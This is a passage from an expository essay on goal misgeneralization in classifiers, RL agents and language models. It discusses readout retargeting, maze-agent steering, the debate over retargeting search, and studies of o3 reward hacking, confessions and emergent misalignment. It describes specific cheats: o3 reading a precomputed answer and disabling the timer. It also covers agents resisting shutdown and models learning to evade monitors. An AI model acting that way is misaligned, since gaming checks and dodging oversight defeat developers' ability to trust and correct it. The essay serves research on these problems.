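If we treat a wrong goal as an underweighted feature, each part of the classifier needs a counterpart in the agent:

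| In a classifier | In an agent |
|---|---|
| Representation | The activations computed from the agent's observations, and from its memory if it has one |
| Readout (the last linear layer) | Whatever turns those activations into actions, such as a policy network or a planner with a reward model |
| Core feature (the bird) | What the designer wants the agent to pursue (the coin) |
| Spurious feature (the background) | The proxy (the right-hand end, or the partner's route) |
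| Group-balanced data | Situations where the goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, with reward for the intended one |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the situations in the last row proxy-distinguishing.

The comparison works well for Monster Gridworld, another example from Shah and colleagues. An agent on a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy one monster each. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

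The agent only partly preferred shields. It collected more of them than an agent trained on long episodes, but fewer than one that always preferred them would have. This resembles the two-feature classifier, which still gave the core feature some weight. The agent also clearly responded to both apples and monsters, so at least part of its trouble was probably the weight it gave them. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

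Langosco and colleagues are more doubtful about extending the distinction to classifiers, because they find goal and capability failures difficult to tell apart in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. A classifier has no environment to act in and gives one answer per picture, so the skill of recognising birds is hard to separate from the aim of labelling them.

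Shah and colleagues count spurious correlations in image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. In one of their examples, every wolf in a classifier's training photos was in snow, and the classifier then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. They list the intended goal as detecting wolves, the actual goal as detecting snow, and the capability as "image feature detection". That description of the capability is too vague to establish whether the network could recognise a wolf, which we would need to know before retraining its last layer.

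### Skills that serve both goals

An agent that runs past the coin can still jump gaps and avoid enemies. These skills are as useful for reaching the right-hand end as for reaching the coin, so they show that the agent has learned what the two goals have in common. But it could have all of them without encoding coins, so we can't conclude from them that only its aim is wrong.

The behaviour of CoinRun agents gives little sign that they learned anything beyond reaching the end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had probably been collecting coins by accident on its way to the end. Its network may still have encoded the coin and ignored it, as some of the digit classifiers did with the lower digit. Behaviour alone can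 neither support this possibility nor rule it out.

Experiments with more varied training also leave open whether the original agent already had a representation of the coin that a new readout could use. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. These agents, like those Langosco and colleagues trained with some randomly placed coins, learned with varied coin positions from the start, so the results show only that suitable data can produce an agent with the intended goal. The counterpart of deep feature reweighting would be to freeze the original agent's representation and retrain only what comes after it.

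### Where the goal is stored

It is not obvious which part of an agent to retrain. In the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues, the policy and the critic had learned different proxies, so correcting only the critic would leave the policy running to the right. The version that Shah and colleagues trained passes its representation through a memory before it reaches the policy, so a target could depend on what the agent has stored from earlier steps. A linear repair could still work, but the success of deep feature reweighting in classifiers does not guarantee it.

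*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a design in which the goal would be easier to find. A model-based agent has a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model, which predicts the reward in each state. The agent imagines many possible sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each and follows the most promising one. In principle, someone could replace the reward model and keep the rest. Many agents have no separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues think a single network could still learn to represent outcomes and plans implicitly, but they consider it an open question how far existing networks do so.

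Goals and capabilities can overlap even when an agent has separate parts for them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Judging a target depends on capability, because the agent has to work out what it can do and how it would reach the target. Better estimates therefore reduce both kinds of failure, since they also make the agent less likely to favour a bad target.

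### When better features make things worse

In the classifier experiments, a better representation gave a new readout more information to use. Ngo and colleagues point out that in an agent, a better model of the world can increase goal misgeneralization. If the reward model has a systematic bias, a more accurate transition model helps the agent plan more competently for the wrong outcome. The anti-expert partner is a small-scale example. The better an agent is at following this partner, the lower it scores, while an agent that did nothing would usually score 0 or 1.

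A classifier with a bad readout also gives worse answers when it represents the background more accurately, but those answers do not affect which picture it sees next. An agent's actions determine which situations it meets, so a wrong goal can lead it further and further from its training conditions. Shah and colleagues show this in a game where an agent is rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learns continuously, without separate training and test stages. While it is still unskilled, chopping faster is always better. Once it becomes skilled, it cuts down nearly all the trees and gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some standing.

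Deep feature reweighting can use a fixed set of balanced examples for the repair. But changing an agent's policy leads it into new situations, where its representation may be less reliable and the repair examples may no longer be typical. Retargeting an agent may therefore require some data collected from the retargeted agent itself.

Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable model might understand the designer's intended goal without adopting it, because the training algorithm selects for low loss and for whatever the network learns easily. They expect policies to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward. Training on a wider range of tasks removes many spurious correlations, but some could survive. For example, many tasks require acquiring resources, so training could keep reinforcing that as a goal in itself. Unlike a classifier's last layer, a system that models its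 own training could also behave well during retraining to keep its goals from changing.

### Which generalizes further

Researchers disagree about whether a system's capabilities or its alignment (its pursuit of what people want) is more likely to survive in new conditions. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares argues that capabilities generalize further. His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them hunger and sexual desire as proxies. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but they did not start to pursue it. They kept enjoying good food and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

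To explain the difference, Soares compares good capabilities to an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and a simple logical structure underlies them. But what the system optimizes for is a free parameter, and nothing comparable pulls it towards what we want. He expects systems to eventually become highly capable far outside their training conditions, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He thinks habits such as accepting shutdown will then fail, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

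*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, adds a mechanism based on spurious correlations learned in training. Suppose the training data taught a model that answers to problems with logarithms almost always begin with a 2. In use, this habit leads to wrong results, such as code that fails to run or a simulated bridge that behaves oddly, and a capable model can trace the error and correct it. Suppose instead that training meant to make a model kind also gave it a desire to make people dependent on it. The model might notice this desire, but nothing in the outside world would show that it is an error. Whether the model tries to remove the desire depends on its other goals.

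Beren Millidge (2024) takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. His first argument is that judging outcomes is easy compared with bringing them about. He infers this from reward models, which score a language model's answers when developers train it on human preferences. Developers often build the reward model by adding a small network or a single linear layer to the language model's existing representation, and this works without much effort.

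He also points out that checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. People write a great deal about their values, so he expects a model that learns from their writing to pick up those values mostly without extra effort. He does not claim this solves the problem. A policy trained hard against a reward model may find answers that score well for bad reasons, and he says he does not fully understand how to instil values in the parts of a system that act without explicit planning.

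Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of alignment. Millidge is mainly talking about whether a system can recognise a good outcome, which depends on its representation and on a readout fitted to it. He should therefore expect a small readout, trained on familiar cases, to stay accurate in new situations even where the agent's skills begin to fail. Soares is talking about what the system's behaviour aims at. He could accept that such a readout would be accurate, and he writes that a language model's success at moral questions is not much evidence either way. His view suggests that better representations alone will not move the agent's own readout towards the intended goal, and that a corrected readout may lose its influence as the system becomes more capable.

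The classifier results support Millidge in one respect, since a small readout is often enough if the representation is good and the examples are balanced. The CoinRun critic, which assigned value to the wall but not to the coin, is a counterexample to any general claim that judging outcomes generalizes well. But its training never separated the wall from the coin and included no human writing about coins, so it is weak evidence about the language models Millidge has in mind.

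*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews the dispute and attributes part of it to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely people will supervise them, though its author ends up mostly pessimistic. These assumptions also matter for the readout. While people supervise a system closely, they can keep collecting cases where it goes wrong and use them to correct the readout. A system acting alone in new conditions has to rely on its existing readout.

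## Redirecting an agent that pursues the wrong goal

A developer who finds that a classifier gives too little weight to the bird can throw away the last layer and fit a new one. To do the same for an agent, someone has to find out what its network represents and which part of the network sets the target. Researchers have mostly tried this on small agents in mazes and simple games, where they can see the agent's options and check how changing something in its network affects what it does.

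### A mouse with two goals

Besides CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues used a game in which a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The mazes varied, but in training the cheese was always in a region at the top right. The researchers trained separate networks on regions of different sizes, from a single square upwards, and tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The larger the training region, the more often the mouse found the cheese, but the networks still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

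In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the network trained with a 5-by-5 region. The network has 3.5 million parameters. At each step, it takes an image of the maze as input and assigns a probability to each of five actions: moving in one of four directions or staying put.

To find out when the network pursues the wrong goal, they collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region. Each maze had a decision square, where the route to the cheese split from the route to the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes and headed for the corner in others, so the same network sometimes pursued the intended goal and sometimes the proxy.

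Three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two points. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is odd, because only the number of steps determines how soon the mouse can get its reward. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it.

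This looks a lot like the classifier with two features. Both the cheese and the corner influence the behaviour, and the situation determines which influence is stronger.

### Eleven channels

About halfway through the network, the representation has 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues compared these grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places, and identified by eye eleven channels in which the high values followed the cheese.

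A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so they tested for an effect by running the network on one maze with the values in the eleven channels replaced by values from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should otherwise make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere.

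They also measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square, in 30 mazes, and repeated the test with eleven other channels chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place | Values from a maze with the cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

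The position of the cheese matters only in the first row, as expected. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing the chosen channels disturbed the network more than replacing the others, so the chosen channels probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. Averaging over all squares can also hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse must make a decision.

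### Changing one number

If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, changing the channels should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to 5.5 at the grid position matching a maze square they chose. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They did not retrain the network or collect new data.

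To measure how well this works, they calculated a score for each target square. Let $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ be the moves along the shortest path from the start to the target, and let $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ be the probability that the network gives to the right move at step $i$. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all eleven channels. These scores are better for comparing edits than for judging how reliable each edit is, because they are not success rates. If the network gave each correct move a probability of 0.695, the chance of following a ten-step path without a wrong or idle move would be $0.695^{10}$, or about 2.6%. The mouse reaches the target more often than that because it can hesitate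 or double back and still arrive.

The edits gave only partial control. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top right corner, though they improved the odds of reaching the target at every distance. When Mini and colleagues copied in channel values from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse still mostly followed the old proxy and went to the top right.

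### Seeing the cheese and wanting it

Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the mouse pursued each goal. They recorded the activations for a maze with the cheese in it, subtracted the activations for the same maze without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. They made a top-right vector in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a version in which a path reaches all the way into the corner. They then added or subtracted these vectors while the network was running:

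| | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | No effect on cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right vector | More corner-seeking | No reduction in corner-seeking |

Repairing this agent would mean making it seek the cheese more or the corner less, but neither intervention worked. The two interventions that did work made it seek the cheese less or the corner more, which worsens the misgeneralization.

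Part of the explanation is that the cheese vector seems to affect what the mouse sees. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. So the vector mostly encodes the presence of cheese at a particular location, and adding it gives the network no new information when the cheese is already visible there.

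The edit to channel 55 has a similar limitation. It changes where the network locates the cheese, but not how the later layers respond to that location. Deep feature reweighting instead keeps the representation and changes the readout. The maze experiments show that the representation includes the position of the cheese and that the readout uses it. Nobody has yet shown that a new readout could make the mouse prefer cheese to corners.

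We would also expect a representation of the cheese to be easier to find in this network than a representation of the coin in a CoinRun agent. The cheese could appear on different squares of the 5-by-5 region, so locating it was of some use during training. The networks trained on 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right. We don't know whether they had a representation of cheese that they did not use or had none.

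### The missing test in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the coin was always in the same place relative to the end wall, so training did even less to teach the agent to locate it. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's policy and critic learned different proxies from shared layers.

This is some evidence that the target can depend on the readout, but it doesn't show whether the shared layers encode the coin. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, though they warn that such maps are hard to interpret. The end wall, enemies and buzzsaws stood out, and the coin occasionally did too.

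The direct test would be to freeze the shared layers and train a probe to locate the coin in levels where it is placed at random. No published probe of this kind on a misgeneralizing CoinRun agent is known, nor is any attempt to retrain only the agent's policy head. The probe would also need a control, because the coin is visually distinctive and a probe might locate it just as well from the raw image or from an untrained network.

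The agents' behaviour gives little evidence about what they represent. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained with the paper's own method, ACE, went back for the coin in the same situation and collected coins in 65.42% of levels overall. As with the results from varied coin positions, this improvement could come from either a better readout or a better representation.

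### Transplanting weights

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research from June 2025, includes a probe with a control and a direct change to the agent's weights. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters. It plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The game rewards many achievements, so it seemed a good place to look for a general ability that could serve different goals.

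The probes predicted very accurately what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or craft. Probes trained on the raw observation were also very accurate, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the activations stored a goal. Steering the agent with the directions the probes had learned did not make it pursue other goals either.

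Changing the weights worked better. The researcher took copies of the agent, which had originally been trained for a billion steps, and trained them for another 50 million with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows or only for making torches, while penalising large changes to the weights. The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new goal as the fully retrained copy. When the researcher copied in the weights for two goals at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

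The change that redirects this agent is small, as in deep feature reweighting, but finding it took a new reward and 5% of the original training steps, and the changed weights could be anywhere in the network. The write-up suggests that the agent may have a collection of reflexes, each tied to a goal that was useful in training, and that extra training may strengthen some of them. In that case, no single place holds the agent's current goal, and it is unclear how to make the agent pursue a goal it never practised.

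### Values left over from earlier training

The simplest way to redirect an agent is to train it further on the intended goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what happens to the old goal when a developer does this.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through 8-by-8 mazes and reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. They tested all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The tests used 24 objects, some in colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

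Nothing in training required the agents to behave consistently in these tests. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. An agent's choices in unfamiliar mazes therefore mostly follow a stable ranking, so we can ask how the second stage of training changed that ranking.

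After the second stage, agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model of how values change. In a simple version, the value of an object is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed value, say 1, and then stops. If $\phi$ marks the features of the goal with ones and all other features with zeros, the weights $w$ become

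$$w' = w + \frac{1 - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Suppose all the weights start at zero and an agent trains on red rings, then on red crosses:

| Training | Red | Ring | Cross | Value of a red ring | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red rings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red rings, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

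After the first stage, a red cross already has half of the required value because it is red. The second stage adds the other half, divided between "red" and "cross". Nothing lowers the weight on "ring", so in this example the agent ends up preferring its old goal to the one it trained on last. It would still reach every red cross during the second stage, because those mazes contain no rings.

The numbers in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements. The full model also includes a matrix $S$, which lets some features gain value faster than others and allows training on one feature to affect another. The model has 57 fitted settings in total, and it predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than any alternative Brown and Young tried. Even when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two.

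Further training of this kind is therefore a poor way to remove an old goal. In the example, the agent never has to choose between a ring and a cross during the second stage, so the data don't disambiguate the goal. Brown and Young also trained some agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. In their model, such an object competes with the goal, so training lowers the value of features that only the unrewarded object has. If the developer knows the old proxy, it makes sense to put it in the new training mazes as an unrewarded object. Deep feature reweighting avoids part of the problem by discarding the old readout instead of adjusting it.

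The effect of training order is less certain. A version of the model without the order of the two stages did almost as well as the full model, while a version based on only the last stage was clearly worse. An agent's values seem to depend mainly on everything it trained on, and less on what came first. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

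### Just retarget the search

The edits to the maze network moved a target to another square. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a much more ambitious version, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It requires very good interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network computes. He argues that such tools would let us set the goal of an advanced AI directly.

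The strategy depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI forms an internal concept of something we would be happy for it to aim at, such as human values or what the user intends. This would follow from some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes as the claim that many different kinds of minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, which can be given many different targets and work out how to reach them.

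If both assumptions hold, there are three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

On this view, a goal works like a pointer from the AI's search to one of the concepts the AI has already learned. Someone can point the search at a different concept without changing the search or the concepts. This is a purer form of the idea behind deep feature reweighting, because redirecting the pointer requires only the location of the concept, while training a new last layer requires labelled examples to find the right weights. *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* suggests that retargeting could greatly reduce the data needed to align an AI whose concepts are close to ours.

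*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* points out that redirecting an agent requires knowing which goal we want and how the agent encodes it, and that both are hard problems. *The pointer resolution problem* says that the AI may have concepts corresponding to what we care about, but they could be very fuzzy. A search aimed at a fuzzy concept might find plans that fit the concept but not what we meant by it.

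Wentworth accepts several of these difficulties. He expects that developers will have to write the target in the AI's own concepts, since a ready-made one may not exist, and he guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". He also thinks developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed system becomes too capable. Most importantly, the strategy doesn't specify which target to choose. He thinks a superintelligent system aimed at almost the right target would be a disaster, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to use on superintelligent systems.

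He claims that retargeting would solve the other half of the problem, getting the system to pursue the target once someone has chosen it. He argues that if either assumption fails, many rival proposals have problems too, or the system may not be very dangerous.

### Search and heuristics

Rohin Shah, first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, challenged the assumption about search in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He considers it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Searching through plans is also slow. A system that can do $10^{15}$ calculations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating those plans, and redirecting the final choice may not achieve much.

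Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes, ranks each partial route $n$ by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. It extends the most promising route first, so a good estimate saves a great deal of work. The estimate $h$ is a heuristic, a shortcut that is usually helpful without being exact.

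Shah's second objection was that heuristics are often specific to a goal, so someone who retargets the search would have to replace the heuristics too, and it isn't clear how. Wentworth answered that a system can generate heuristics automatically by solving an easier version of its problem. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to estimate how far away the target is. This works for any target in the maze. He expects many heuristics to depend on the environment in this way, not on the goal.

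Shah and Wentworth then discovered that they had been imagining different systems. Shah imagined an AI that is one large search with a single fixed goal. Training would likely fill such a system with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth imagined an AI that uses search as a tool, calling it repeatedly to solve smaller problems. In that case, we would retarget only the outermost call and let the system keep choosing its own subgoals.

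Wentworth also pointed to people, who can take on jobs as different as settling a neighbour's complaint and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He thinks someone with full access to a human brain could basically retarget it, although the result would be very different from a normal person. Shah doubts this, but he agreed that Wentworth's design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expects real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

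Results from small agents give each of them some support. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that pushes boxes around a grid and has no built-in planning procedure. The researchers used linear probes on its activations to predict, for each square, whether and how the agent would later step onto it and in which direction it would push a box off it, and they could read the agent's plans from these predictions. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, which reviews this work, says that the agent searches from both ends of the problem but that its environment makes retargeting infeasible. So training can produce search without anyone designing it, which makes Shah's low prior less persuasive. The Craftax agent looks more like what he expects, since its skills seem to be tied to particular goals.

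The maze network falls in between. It could use its navigation skills to reach squares that Mini and colleagues chose, which fits Wentworth's claim that many skills don't depend on the goal. It was worse at reaching squares away from the route to the corner. This could mean that some of its skills were specific to the old goal, or only that it still tended to head for the corner.

Shah also prefers other methods because they can use imperfect interpretability tools. For example, if one AI could show that another was thinking about dangerous pathogens, that would be a useful warning even if nobody understood the rest of its reasoning. Retargeting can't use such partial information. The maze results weaken this objection a little, because eleven channels picked by eye were enough for partial control. But those edits didn't remove the agent's pull towards the corner, and a much more capable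 agent under partial control could still pursue its old goal in the situations that matter most.

### Counting pawns

Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* illustrated the point about heuristics with the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish searches through possible moves, and we could in principle give this search a different target, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But the engine is strong largely because it also has specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. These wouldn't help with the new target, nor would its tables of solved endgames, so someone would have to compute new tables. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably require a separate learning process.

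The reply, which a later comment suggests was Wentworth's, accepts that most tasks reward specialised shortcuts, but adds that systems relying on them won't be generally intelligent and that most of the extreme risk comes from systems that are. A system that can handle problems unlike those it trained on must have methods that work for more than one goal.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that retargeting is impossible, but it doesn't show that retargeting would be easy. The commenter pointed out that people are general too, yet are far better at some things than at others. A general AI could likewise be much less capable at its new goal than at its old one. In a competitive world it might lose out to systems that hadn't been retargeted, and the commenter expected the gap to be large. A third participant was less worried, and thought that people with tools this good could probably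 retarget all the AIs that mattered, which would do well enough.

The chess example also shows a difficulty with the more modest aim of repairing a single agent. A retargeted Stockfish would need practice at collecting pawns, and practice requires a way to score the results. Pawns are easy to count, but if the new target were something like "what the user intends", the developer would need a reliable way to score that too. This would bring back much of the work that the pointer was meant to avoid.

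## Language models that know the intended behaviour and do something else

We can ask a language model whether its designers wanted it to behave as it did, which we can't ask a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. The language model's answers are some evidence of whether it could recognise the intended behaviour while doing something else. If it could, a little further training might correct its behaviour, as training a new last layer corrects a classifier.

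Training can change a language model's behaviour in several ways, though, and they differ in what they leave behind:

- The readout may change, so that the same internal information leads to a different answer.
- Training may select a different persona. A language model learns from text by and about all kinds of people, so it can answer in the manner of many characters, and further training can make one of them the default.
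- The model's knowledge may change, so that it gains or loses the ability to tell the intended behaviour from the alternatives.

Deep feature reweighting changes the weights of the readout, but a model could switch persona with those weights unchanged. The switch changes something in the representation, roughly what sort of character is speaking, and the later layers use that information as they did before.

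### Asking o3 about its own cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released that year. The organisation tests what AI systems can do on their own, mostly with programming and research tasks.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer to compare with the program's output. o3's program searched the running process for that answer and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

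METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted, so it wasn't just saying no whenever it was questioned. On those tasks, the model may have misunderstood what people wanted, or the instructions may have been ambiguous.

METR contrasts this with older examples of reward hacking, such as an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it lacked the intended concept and had no way to know that it was cheating. But o3 seems to have had the intended concept and acted against it.

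The question is a weaker test than a probe on the activations, because o3 answered it with the finished plan in front of it, and judging a finished plan is easier than judging each step while writing one. The ten answers show that the model could classify the plan correctly when asked, but not that it was making the same judgement as it wrote the code. Its reasoning does at least show that the hacks were deliberate. OpenAI ran METR's classifier for plans to hack on the private reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries. In the flagged cases that METR read, the reasoning was very similar to the strategy that o3 described in its output.

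How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and occurred in every run on one of them. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted it to try. Harder tasks or different software around the model could explain part of the gap.

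METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of four instructions added to the prompt. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. A clear instruction might have been enough if the intended behaviour only needed more weight. METR admits that the research scenario was rather contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. The model might also treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

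METR's explanation resembles the one for Waterbirds. METR's test tasks look more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than like the conversations where they train models to follow instructions. The model may therefore have learned to give the user's wishes much less weight in score-based tasks than in conversations.

Training against the hacks is difficult. A developer could penalise a model whenever a monitor model catches it cheating, but any cheating the monitor misses would go unlabelled. "Don't cheat" and its proxy, "don't get caught", would then fit the training data equally well. METR cites evidence that strong training of this kind leads models to get around the monitor. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fixing those, without punishing the model.

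### Confessions

OpenAI researchers tried to make a model's knowledge of its own misconduct more useful. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its main answer with a confession, a second output that describes how well the answer complied with the letter and spirit of the instructions.

The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the main answer, so a model that has cheated loses no reward by admitting it. Joglekar and colleagues expect this to work as long as telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, which seems more likely than not when the alternative is inventing a consistent cover story.

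When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. We can treat the answer and the confession as two readouts from much the same representation, the first directed at a high score and the second at an accurate report. They give different accounts of the same work, much as a probe and a classifier's own last layer can give different outputs for the same input.

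As with a probe, the training could create the ability by teaching a model to notice faults it would otherwise have missed. The improvement was modest, which suggests that much of the ability was already there. The model also reads its own answer before confessing, so a good confession, like o3's "no", is partly evidence of skill at reviewing finished work.

A confession doesn't by itself correct the main answer, but it gives someone else the chance to reject that answer. It also can't include a fault that the model fails to identify as one.

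### Insecure code and the villain

A small amount of further training can also change a model's behaviour for the worse. Betley, Tan and colleagues report an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

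The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but when asked questions unrelated to programming, it also claimed that AIs should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. On eight open-ended questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was identical, so learning to write security holes can't have made the model malicious. The two sets of insecure-code examples differ in what they imply about the assistant, who is helping a teacher in one and harming an unsuspecting user in the other.

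The insecure-code model still often refused harmful requests, and it behaved differently from models that the researchers trained to comply with them, so the training had not just removed its tendency to refuse.

All this fits a change of persona. A simple way to picture it is as a mixture of two characters, an ordinary assistant and a villain:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = (1-p)\,P_{\text{assistant}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) + p\,P_{\text{villain}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

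Harmful code is much more typical of the villain, so training on it raises $p$. Because the answer to every question depends on $p$, advice about marriage or money changes along with the code. By the same reasoning, a few examples of decent behaviour should lower $p$ again. This account is too simple, since the share of misaligned answers varied a lot between questions, but it explains why narrow data can have wide effects.

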